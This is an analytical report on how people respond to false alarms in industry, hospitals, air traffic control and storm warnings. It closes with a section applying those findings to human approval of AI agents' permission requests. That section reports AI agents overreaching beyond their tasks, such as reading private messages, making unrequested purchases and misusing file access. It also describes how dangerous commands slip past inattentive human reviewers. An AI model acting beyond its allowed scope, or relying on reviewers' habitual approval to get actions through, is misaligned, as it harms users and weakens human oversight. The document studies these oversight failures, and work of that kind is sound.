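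Each new alarm had two parts. One, two or three musical notes indicated low, medium or high urgency, and an everyday sound indicated the section of the mill. Operators heard a water drop for washing, a breaking twig for wood chipping and a hissing kettle for cooking. The most urgent alarms also repeated more often. The operators helped refine the design through about 13 versions, and the final version ran for 11 weeks.

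Operators then found it significantly easier to tell which section had caused an alarm and, for wood chipping, how urgent it was. On a scale from −2 to 2, their rating of the sounds' usefulness rose from −0.82 to 1.04, and their satisfaction rose from −1.05 to 1.21. These gains are large, but the researchers also moved the speakers and changed how often alarms repeated, so urgency mapping may not explain all of them. The operators had also helped design the system they were rating, and the researchers did not measure whether operators responded faster to problems.

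### The revised medical standard

The international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, moved in a similar direction in 2020. Its previous alarms were five-note melodies, which were hard to learn and, according to *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy*, unnecessarily uniform. *Re-Sounding Alarms* explains that each new alarm pairs an "auditory icon", a sound that suggests the source of the problem, with a "pointer" that indicates urgency. The pointer has one note for low urgency, three for medium and ten for high.

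These numbers happen to fit the power law quite well. With Hellier and Edworthy's exponent for repetitions, three notes should seem about 2.1 times as urgent as one, and ten about 2.3 times as urgent as three, so the steps would be nearly equal. This is only a rough check, since the exponent comes from different sounds with at most six repetitions.

Cunningham and McGregor describe a 2017 experiment in which 194 people tried to recognise and locate sounds from one of four new designs for medical alarms. Designs with icons, word rhythms and simple acoustic metaphors all did better than the old standard's sounds, and icons did best. In *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* (Edworthy, Talbot and Martin, 2025), volunteers monitored three simulated four-minute scenarios, with cardiac, oxygen and technical problems, while doing a separate vigilance task. They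 responded significantly more accurately to icons than to older tonal alarms.

Both results mainly concern whether people know what an alarm means. They give good reason to prefer icons to melodies, but a nurse who recognises a cardiac alarm may still doubt that it is true. The volunteers also had only a few minutes with the alarms, whereas a nurse may hear the same icon for years.

### Whether people respond faster

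Urgent sounds seem to speed up responses as well as raise urgency ratings. In *The Relationship between Task Performance, Reaction Time, and Perceived Urgency*, Edworthy, Hellier and colleagues (2000) had people respond to warnings of high, medium or low urgency while doing a tracking task. People responded fastest to the high-urgency warning. In a second experiment, each warning signalled people to do an addition task, and its urgency either matched or did not match the difficulty of the sum. People again responded fastest to the most urgent warnings, but mismatches harmed performance in some conditions. A needlessly urgent sound may therefore harm performance even when the person responds quickly.

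Suied, Susini and McAdams (2008), in *Evaluating Warning Sound Urgency With Reaction Times*, also found that people doing tracking tasks that simulated driving reacted faster when the pulses of a warning came closer together. Perceived urgency could explain this, but so could people waiting for a second pulse before reacting, which takes longer when the pulses are far apart. Irregular timing between pulses could also capture people's attention.

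In an experiment by James and James, twelve employees of a British aerospace research centre heard one of nine spoken warnings and pressed the matching key. They were slowest when the voice came alone, faster when a plain tone preceded it and fastest when one of three priority sounds did. This effect probably has little to do with urgency. The keys were in three colours that matched the priority sounds, so a listener who recognised the sound had only three keys to choose from. James and James suggest that having fewer options made responses faster.

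Their timing also favoured the added sounds. They measured response times from the start of the voice, which always came 1.5 seconds into the warning, after either a tone or silence. In a cockpit, a voice warning without a tone could start immediately. American researchers who timed responses from the start of the tone had concluded that the tone delayed pilots too much. An alerting sound therefore has to save more time than it takes to play, unless the pilot would otherwise miss the message.

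All these tasks required people to respond to the warnings, so the experiments measured how quickly people responded, not whether they chose to. That choice matters more when many alarms are false. Many were false in Bliss and colleagues' experiment, and urgency had only a modest effect on how often students responded.

### When urgent alarms are usually false

Urgency mapping, as researchers usually define it, depends on the hazard and not on the alarm's PPV. Suppose one alarm is true 10% of the time, and when it is true, each second of delay loses 5 points. Another is true 90% of the time, and when it is true, each second of delay loses 1 point. Mapping gives the first alarm the more urgent sound. But the expected loss per second of delay is 0.5 points for the first and 0.9 for the second, so an operator who hears both should usually respond to the second first.

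A designer could instead base urgency on the expected harm from delay, which is PPV multiplied by the harm each second of delay would cause if the alarm were true. But a rare catastrophe might then get a quiet signal. Showing likelihood separately avoids this, because the operator can see that an alarm is both very serious and probably false, and can check it quickly before doing anything drastic.

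Park and Jang suggest that listeners may come to treat inappropriately urgent voice warnings as "crying wolf". This is plausible, since a sound that usually precedes nothing is weak evidence of a pressing danger, but their experiments included no false alarms. A better test would combine urgent and mild sounds with high and low PPVs and run long enough for people to learn the PPVs. If urgency works mainly by capturing attention, the urgent sound should keep some of its advantage over the mild one at a low PPV. If it works by convincing people that they have little time, that advantage should shrink as they learn that most of the alarms are false.

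*Investigating the effect of urgency and modality of pedestrian alert warnings* (Large, Kim and colleagues, 2019) found that earlier warnings gave drivers a greater margin of safety. Drivers accepted them about as well as later ones, despite relatively high false-alarm rates. Drivers may forgive early warnings easily because they demand little, but acceptance in one study does not show that drivers would keep responding for years.

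Sirkka and colleagues note that making a sound more urgent can easily make it more annoying. This annoyance does not depend on whether people believe the alarm, and a false alarm annoys them as much as a true one. At a PPV of 9%, there are about ten false alarms for every true one. Some changes add much more urgency than annoyance, however, such as shortening the gaps between pulses.

The paper mill shows how annoyance can do more harm than disbelief. An operator who doubts an alarm may still respond late or check it occasionally, but one who turns off the speakers won't hear even the reliable alarms. The redesigned alarms therefore became quieter as they repeated, and even the most urgent paused for two minutes after ten repetitions. Alarms of very low urgency had no musical notes, only the sound of a breaking twig.

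## Responses to false alarms in hospitals, air traffic control and storm warnings

Most participants in the experiments so far were students who worked with an alarm for an hour or two and lost a few points if they ignored a true one. Air traffic controllers, nurses and people in tornado-prone areas hear alarms for years and have far more to lose. Their behaviour is harder to study because researchers cannot choose how many alarms are false and often cannot tell afterwards which ones were.

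### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

A controller's radar display shows a conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to come closer than the rules allow. After several incidents in which controllers seemed not to respond properly, managers at the FAA, the American aviation regulator, asked for a study. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, matched voice recordings to 607 conflict alerts. They counted any message to a pilot or another controller that dealt with the conflict as a response, even if it came before the alert.

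Controllers did not respond to 51% of the alerts. The share was 62% in en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 44% in terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. For low-altitude warnings, the shares were higher, at 91% and 61% respectively.

Many of the unanswered alerts needed no response, although in a laboratory this pattern would look like a strong cry-wolf effect. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample led to an operational error, such as letting two aircraft get too close. Of the aircraft involved in en route conflict alerts, 52% had a special status, such as military planes in their own airspace or training flights that had arranged their manoeuvres beforehand. In other cases, the controller may have judged that the aircraft would pass safely, or the pilot may have been talking to a neighbouring controller. Some controllers may also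 have missed the alert, but the recordings cannot show how many.

A controller may also have no reason to respond to an alert because they have already dealt with the conflict. Suppose a controller sees two aircraft converging and tells one of them to turn. The pilot needs time to reply and start the turn, and en route radar updates each position only every 12 seconds. Until the system detects the turn, it projects the old course, so it can still give an alert after the controller has acted.

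Of the aircraft that received a response from controllers, 67% received it before the alert. Allendoerfer and colleagues counted these early messages as responses. A study that counted only actions after the alert would have recorded fewer responses, although some controllers acted both before and after it. If no controller who acted early had acted again, such a study would have recorded no response to about 87% of alerts in en route centres and 81% in terminal facilities. Early action may also explain why some alerts were very short. In en route centres, 31% lasted 12 seconds or less, but a controller, pilot and aircraft need at least 20 seconds to respond to an alert.

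The researchers used the same two figures, 81% and 87%, as their upper estimates of the share of "nuisance alerts", which are correct by the system's rules but give the controller no useful information. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008) gave only the lower figures of 44% and 62%, which cover the unanswered alerts. Both estimates treat the lack of a response as evidence that no response was needed, so they would count an alert as a nuisance even if a controller had wrongly ignored it and the aircraft had missed each other by luck.

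The data also cannot show whether needless alerts make controllers worse at answering necessary ones. Allendoerfer and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on research from other fields, including the 70% figure discussed earlier, which is not a minimum PPV. The absence of errors in 1,573 alerts is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 500.

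### Looking for a cry-wolf effect among controllers

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, tested the cry-wolf effect more directly by separating true alerts from false ones. They analysed aircraft tracks around 495 en route conflict alerts, of which 45% were false, with a range of 28% to 58% across centres. If false alerts had a cry-wolf effect, controllers at centres with a higher share of them should have missed more true alerts or responded to them later.

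Centres with more false alerts had more non-responses, but there was no evidence that the extra non-responses were to true alerts or that controllers responded more slowly. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference version covering 497 alerts at five facilities, adds that losses of separation were no more common at these centres. As in the FAA study, controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert.

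Controllers who can tell true alerts from false ones would leave more alerts unanswered at centres where more alerts are false. If they answered every true alert and no false one, they would respond to 72% of alerts at the centre with the fewest false alerts and 42% at the centre with the most, without missing any real conflicts.

These results are consistent with the laboratory evidence. The PPVs ranged from 42% to 72%, and participants in the chemical plant experiment seldom ignored alarms in that range when they could check them, as controllers can by looking at the radar. A comparison of five facilities could also easily miss a small effect.

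Allendoerfer and colleagues urged the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, while Wickens and colleagues saw no need to change the alert algorithms substantially. Wickens and colleagues have the better evidence on whether false alerts cause controllers to miss true ones. But a false alert still interrupts a controller who handles it correctly, so reducing false alerts can be worthwhile even without a cry-wolf effect.

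Some systems have a far lower PPV. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes a system in West African upper airspace that gave 315 short-term conflict alerts in 11 months, of which experts judged 313 to be false. One cause was a misalignment in how the system combined position data from different sensors. The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers about how the false alerts affected them. Two true alerts are too few to measure how reliably controllers there respond to true ones.

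### Patient monitors in hospitals

Hospital monitors sound when a reading such as heart rate or blood oxygen goes outside set limits. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that up to 85–99% of intensive-care alarms are false or clinically insignificant. Hospital staff become less responsive to alarms as a result, which they call *alarm fatigue*.

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. The 210 hours of video contained 5,070 alarms. The researchers called an alarm "valid" if it correctly described the child's condition, and "actionable" if it was valid and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation.

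These definitions give very different results. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about patients' conditions were valid but only 13% were actionable. On the general ward, 39% were valid and 1% were actionable. A child's heart rate can be above the monitor's limit when the child needs no help, so the same monitor can have a PPV of 76% or 13%, depending on what counts as a true alarm.

The researchers then timed responses to potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. The clock stopped when the nurse entered or looked in through a door or window. They grouped the alarms by how many non-actionable ones the same patient had produced in the previous two hours:

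| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: time to answer 90% | Ward: median response | Ward: time to answer 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

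In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more needless alarms as after fewer than 30, though only 27 alarms were in the top group (80 or more). On the ward, the median barely changed and was lowest in the top group, but the slowest responses became much slower. The researchers' statistical model shows response times on the ward rising steadily across the three groups, from 7.7 to 11.5 to 15.6 minutes, which obscures the difference between typical and slow responses. The top group did not differ significantly from the middle group in either unit.

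Bonafide and colleagues say that alarm fatigue could explain the delays, but their sample was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the patients were. A nurse who is busy with another patient will respond late whether or not the earlier alarms were needless, and one who has just examined a restless baby may have good reason to think that the next alarm comes from the baby moving.

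Slow responses could also cause needless alarms. If a sensor comes loose while the nurse is busy elsewhere, it may keep setting off alarms until someone fixes it. The later alarms will then follow many needless ones and get a late response, even if the nurse trusts the monitor completely.

The study also compared numbers of non-actionable alarms rather than PPVs. About 99% of the ward's alarms were non-actionable, so the groups there probably differed much more in how many alarms nurses heard than in what share were actionable. As in the earlier queueing example, more alarms can slow responses without any loss of trust.

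Being on camera probably made some nurses respond faster, since four of the 36 said it had. This would explain the results only if the camera affected nurses more when there had been few alarms.

### Later hospital studies

Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017), in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, again found that responses were slow, averaging more than 10 minutes, and that fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), response times depended on how long nurses had been working, how serious the patient's condition was, how many patients each nurse had, and fatigue. Any of these factors, rather than false alarms, could explain slow responses.

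Like an unanswered conflict alert, an unanswered hospital alarm can be harmless if someone is already attending to the problem. In the 2015 study, a clinician was already in the room for 44% of the potentially critical alarms. A system that recorded only whether somebody walked in after the alarm would count these alarms as ignored.

The best test of alarm fatigue would be a trial that cut needless alarms on some wards, left them unchanged on others, and timed the responses to the remaining alarms. Few such trials exist, if any. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* instead reports on intensive-care nurses who used a manual on handling alarms. The share of alarms that received an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. This suggests that guidance can help, but because the study was a before-and-after comparison, other changes on the wards could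 explain the rise. It also does not show what would happen if there were fewer alarms.

Hospitals should be able to reduce the number of alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced most of them, but it would also delay alarms for real emergencies, so a trial would have to measure harm to patients as well as nurses' response times.

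### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested whether this leads to more deaths and injuries by comparing tornado casualties across regions with different shares of false alarms, using data from 1986 onward.

Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, even after researchers accounted for the tornadoes' strength, their frequency and how early the warnings came. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, cite an increase of 29% to 40% from this research, but do not say how large a rise in false alarms it corresponds to.

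Casualties matter most, but they are indirect evidence of how people respond to warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also have weaker housing or more people who never hear the warning. Mobile homes, for example, are one reason for the high death toll in the south-east. Without knowing who took shelter, it is hard to confirm or rule out a cry-wolf effect.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes the forecaster James Spann, who was certain that false alarms killed people in 2011. Almost 80% of the warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false, but that rate was hardly higher than the national average, so it cannot by itself explain why so many people died there.

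Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 severe weather events in 2008–2010 and asked what they had done. People in counties with a higher share of false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. Based on the reported coefficients, a share 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any action and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

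However, once the analysis allowed for other factors, people in those counties did not think that false alarms were more common. About 65% of all respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half the warnings in most areas were false. These ratings also did not predict whether people acted. The findings fit poorly with a cry-wolf explanation, in which false alarms change behaviour by making people doubt warnings. Experience of false alarms could still have made people slower to act, even if they could not say how often warnings were false.

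The statistical evidence is also weaker than one might expect from a sample of 804. The official share of false alarms was a county figure, so it took at most 17 different values, and other differences between the counties could have affected the result. The analysis appears to treat neighbours as independent observations, which would overstate the certainty of its findings. Only 11% of the households the researchers tried to reach took part.

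Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states and found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

That reversal probably does not mean that false alarms encourage people to shelter. People who thought warnings were more accurate were also more likely to act, so those who follow the weather closely may simply give higher ratings for both accuracy and false alarms. Someone who shelters every time will also notice more of the occasions when nothing happens. The finding on actual false alarms is limited instead by the small number of counties with reliable warnings. The average false alarm share was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where no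 warning in five years had been followed by an observed tornado.

Other studies are divided. According to Lim and colleagues, LeClerc and Joslyn's 2015 experiment found that lowering the share of false alarms did not significantly affect compliance with winter weather warnings. An experiment avoids the differences between counties, but its participants face little of the danger or inconvenience of a real storm. Ripberger and colleagues found in 2015 that false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less willing to respond in future, though the study measured intentions rather than behavior. Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) found that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter, the reverse of what Lim and colleagues found. Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods mostly found no effect.

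These results may be mixed partly because households experience a much higher share of false alarms than the official figure. Suppose a quarter of warnings are followed by a tornado, which damages 1% of homes in the warned area. A given home is then damaged after 1 warning in 400. If the official share of false alarms rose from 75% to 85%, this would fall to about 1 in 670. Residents could hardly notice the difference, because their home would be undamaged after almost every warning in both cases. Sheltering would still be worthwhile at 1 in 400 if being caught unprotected is more than about 400 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to the basement.

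People may also judge warnings more generously than forecasters do. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning about something that did not happen as predicted, and 35% described a warning given without good cause. A resident who sees a violent storm after a tornado warning may feel the warning was right, even if the official record counts it as false.

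### Why behaviour at work differs from behaviour in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, an alarm takes attention away from the main task. A controller's main task is watching traffic, so an alert often concerns aircraft the controller is already following. Training and experience also help controllers recognise harmless alerts, such as those about military flights that have arranged to fly close together, whereas laboratory participants often had no way to tell true alarms from false ones. Controllers can therefore ignore many alerts without ignoring a similar share of the dangerous ones.

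Duty can keep people responding even when they are sure an alarm is wrong. In one of the FAA's recordings, a pilot asked why he got low-altitude alerts when he flew an approach correctly. The controller replied that the system had the wrong altitudes for the area, but that controllers were required to pass on the alerts. Controllers can suppress an alert, but Allendoerfer and colleagues report that controllers worry about being blamed if an error follows. Students in an experiment have no such reason to respond to an alarm they think is false.

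Nurses have a duty to respond too, but checking takes them longer. On the wards that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, most alarms about a patient's condition also sent the nurse a text message with the room number and the word "monitor". The message didn't describe the problem, so a nurse outside the room had to go and look. Only about 14 of the ward's 1,431 alarms about patients' conditions were actionable, a PPV one-tenth of the lowest in the chemical plant experiments. Because nurses' checks take longer and find fewer real problems, the effect on them could be larger than in those experiments.

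Years of exposure could make the effect even larger, but most field studies are poorly suited to detecting this. Bonafide and colleagues compared nurses by the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours. A nurse who stopped hurrying to alarms years ago would be slow in every group, so the comparison would not show the change. The comparison of air traffic centres has the same problem. All the centres had many false alerts, so they could look alike even if years of false alerts had made controllers less responsive everywhere.

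The difference between the hospital's two units may reflect a longer-term effect. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care, where 13% of alarms were actionable, and 9.8 minutes on the ward, where 1% were. But intensive-care nurses also had fewer patients, usually one or two each compared with two to four on the ward, and their patients were sicker. Following newly hired nurses through their first years would be a better test, especially if some worked on wards that had already removed most of their needless alarms.

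## How people respond to confirmation requests from AI agents

When an AI agent asks a person to approve or refuse an action, the request works much like an alarm. The terms for alarms translate as follows:

| Alarms | Confirmation requests |
|---|---|
| True alarm | A request that the person ought to refuse |
| False alarm | A needless request, for an action the person would want |
| PPV | The share of requests that the person ought to refuse |
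| Ignoring an alarm | Approving a request unread |
| Complying without checking | Refusing a request unread |
| Cross-checking | Reading the command and the files it affects |
| Silence during a danger | A harmful action that the agent takes without asking |

A confirmation request differs from an alarm because the agent normally waits for an answer. Someone who overlooks a fire alarm is in danger, but overlooking a request only delays the work. The risk comes from approving too easily. Approving takes one keypress and lets the action and the rest of the work proceed, whereas a person who refuses may have to work out what the agent should do instead.

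A smoke alarm sounds only when it detects some sign of smoke, but many agents ask for confirmation before every action of a certain type, such as every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Dangerous and harmless commands are then equally likely to trigger a request, so the PPV equals the base rate. If 1 command in 500 is dangerous, 499 of every 500 requests are needless.

### What users of Claude Code approve

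Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve permission prompts by reflex. It does at least show that users don't accept everything the agent proposes. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, and users may reject a plan just to ask for changes. Some of the gap between 39% and 3% would therefore exist even if users read plans and permission prompts equally carefully.

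The 3% of permission prompts that users refuse is not a PPV. Let r be the share of requests people refuse among those they ought to refuse, and s the share they refuse among needless ones. Then

$$\text{refusal rate} = PPV \times r + (1-PPV) \times s$$

If r is 13.6%, the figure from Anthropic's experiment described below, a refusal rate of 3% is compatible with any PPV from zero to 22%. The PPV is 22% if users never refuse a needless request, and zero if they refuse 3% of needless requests, perhaps because they would prefer a different approach.

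The approval rate also leaves out actions that no longer trigger a request. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users resemble the paper-mill operators who turned off the speakers. Including the actions that run without a request, the share that goes ahead must be well over 97%.

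For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people examined an agent's work depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Someone who approves ten commands in a row just before a deadline may not want the agent to run the eleventh without asking.

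### What developers say about their own approvals

A high approval rate does not show how many requests people read before approving them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. For at least one type, 64% said they often did. The share for any single type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. For each type, then, most developers did not report doing this often, although people may well overstate their own care.

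Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were only slightly less likely than others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. They did not control for how much independence people gave their agents, and those who gave more also approved less carefully, so the result is weak evidence that awareness makes people careless. But it does not support the idea that warning people about incidents will make them read requests.

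### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's experiment tested what people do when a request is dangerous. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

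Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests do not keep people safe, but pointed out that automated review would still have let 11% of the commands through.

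The fall from 17% to 5% looks like a cry-wolf effect, but it explains only a small part of the failure, because 83% of testers already approved the dangerous command early in a session. Shorter sessions would not have prevented most of the approvals. Some testers may have learned to click through prompts in earlier work, and others may have read the command without recognising the danger.

Anthropic published the result while making automated review the default on most of its paid plans, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. With 1,053 testers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 16%. The choice of testers, commands and test environment could change the figure much more than chance, and Anthropic describes each only briefly.

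The testers also had little to lose, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a deleted folder would hurt nobody. Even a tester who read and understood the command could reasonably approve it. Developers protecting their own projects would probably refuse more often. But being evaluated should have made the testers more careful, so it is hard to know how far 13.6% is from the rate in ordinary work.

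Anthropic also doesn't report randomly assigning testers to see the dangerous command early or late. People who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so they may have made up a larger share of the late group. Suppose careful testers refuse 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones refuse 3%, and these rates never change. If careful testers made up 64% of the early group and 9% of the late group, the groups' refusal rates would be 17% and 5%. Such a large difference in the groups' makeup is unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the drop.

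Even if the drop is real, fatigue may not be the cause. Testers may have stopped looking because they had learned to expect harmless requests. Each session contained one planted danger, and the requests before it were presumably harmless. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from past events, someone who has seen only harmless requests should put the chance that the next is dangerous at 1 in 12 after ten requests and 1 in 52 after 50. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to keep the number of requests constant and vary the PPV, which Anthropic never did.

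### When fewer requests are needless

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, came closer to varying the PPV, although that was not the aim. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The tasks required 11 of its 18 actions. Yan calls the other 7 overreach because they went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

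One group had to approve or refuse every action. In another, a language model let eight harmless actions through and people decided on the other ten. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The PPVs below are calculated from Yan's counts, on the assumption that people should refuse actions that overreach.

| When the assistant asked | Requests per person | PPV | Overreach requests approved |
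|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 18 | 39% | 40% |
| After screening by a model | 10 | 70% | 46% |
| Under the person's own rules | 10.9 | 52% | 67% |

The group with the highest PPV approved slightly more overreach than the group that had to answer every request, though the difference is small enough to be chance. If needless requests made people careless, the highest-PPV group should have approved the least. People spent longer on each request when there were fewer of them, about 12 seconds compared with 8, but they did not refuse more overreach.

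This is weak evidence against a cry-wolf effect. Eighteen requests give people little time to stop trusting them, and even the lowest PPV was far higher than is likely in ordinary use. The screened group may also have assumed that the model had already dealt with anything serious.

The results are more puzzling for the group that set its own rules. These people chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which may have felt cautious but only postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the assistant asked about. The comparison is not quite fair, because anyone strongly opposed to a kind of action could have chosen "never" and would then have seen no request. But even counting the actions that such rules blocked, 60% of all overreach in this group went ahead.

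Yan's participants were much better at refusing than Anthropic's testers. Those who answered every request refused 60% of the overreach and only 6% of the necessary actions. They read plain descriptions instead of commands, and they met an unwanted action every few requests. Not all the overreach they approved was a mistake. In this group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people might welcome. As with hospital alarms, the PPV of confirmation requests depends on which ones are counted as true alarms.

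### Requests that are hard to check

In the simulated chemical plant, people who could check an alarm seldom ignored it, but their check always gave the right answer. Reading an agent's command often doesn't show whether it is safe to approve. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet approving it lets the agent run whatever the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and collects 290 public reports of programming agents misusing their access to files. Most of the reports described actual damage or a demonstrated attack, and the rest described weaknesses not yet exploited.

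Zhong and colleagues judged that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do (a few cases involved both). Some commands were too complicated to follow, and others were short but their effects were not visible in the text. For example, an ordinary command to build a program can run code from a malicious component that reads the user's private keys.

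These counts can't show how often requests fail, because people report the files they lost, not the deletions they prevented by refusing, and a user who has turned requests off has not misjudged any particular one. But the 31 unclear requests show that some approvals would have gone wrong even with an attentive user. Sending fewer unnecessary requests would not help a user who reads a dangerous request and doesn't recognize the danger.

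*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information helps people answer confirmation requests. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies detailed invoice data into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

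Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the command. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around a statement of what the action would do, such as send the auditor a file built from detailed invoices.

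| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Statement of consequences | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it better may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the last interface reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log (95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface.

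People also took longer to respond with the better interfaces. At the median times, 100 requests would take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the statement of consequences. Few people would spend that long every day on requests that are nearly all unnecessary.

Needless refusals would also matter more than they did in the experiment. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and that people approve safe and unsafe requests at the same rates as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers. With the short description, they would approve five or six unsafe requests and refuse about 83 legitimate ones. With the statement of consequences, they would approve two or three unsafe requests and refuse about 140 legitimate ones. The statement of consequences is then worth using if an unsafe approval is more than about 19 times as bad as a needless refusal. Counting the extra reading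 time would raise that threshold.

However, people would probably not keep approving at the same rates. The volunteers had good reason to read every request because half were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues suggest that habit becomes the main risk when violations are rare, and call for studies that vary how common violations are.

### Months of reviewing agents' code

Public records of code review can show what happens when people supervise agents for months, which a single session cannot. In code review, the agent submits finished changes to a program, and a person approves them, asks for corrections or only comments. This is a different task from answering a permission prompt.

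Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used about seven months of records to study 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such submissions. They sorted the reviews by each reviewer's experience and divided them into tenths. From the earliest tenth to the latest, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

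Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same. Even among the tenth of reviews made with the most experience, fewer than half ended in approval.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers inspect code less closely after many uneventful reviews. They admit that the agents' code may instead have improved, since the companies behind the main agents updated them during the period, in which case reviewers would be right to approve more of it.

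Their main argument against this is that the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. They argue that people who had simply learned to trust better code would still have inspected it as thoroughly. But the number of comments depends on how many faults a reviewer finds as well as how hard they look. If the code improved, a reviewer who read every line would also approve more and comment less.

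Approvals of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Approval of agents' code rose much more with a reviewer's experience than with the calendar date, which suggests that software updates don't fully explain the rise. However, teams may learn which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them, in which case the code would improve as the reviewer gained experience, whatever the date.

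Review times are also inconclusive. The median delay between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time before anyone opened the code.

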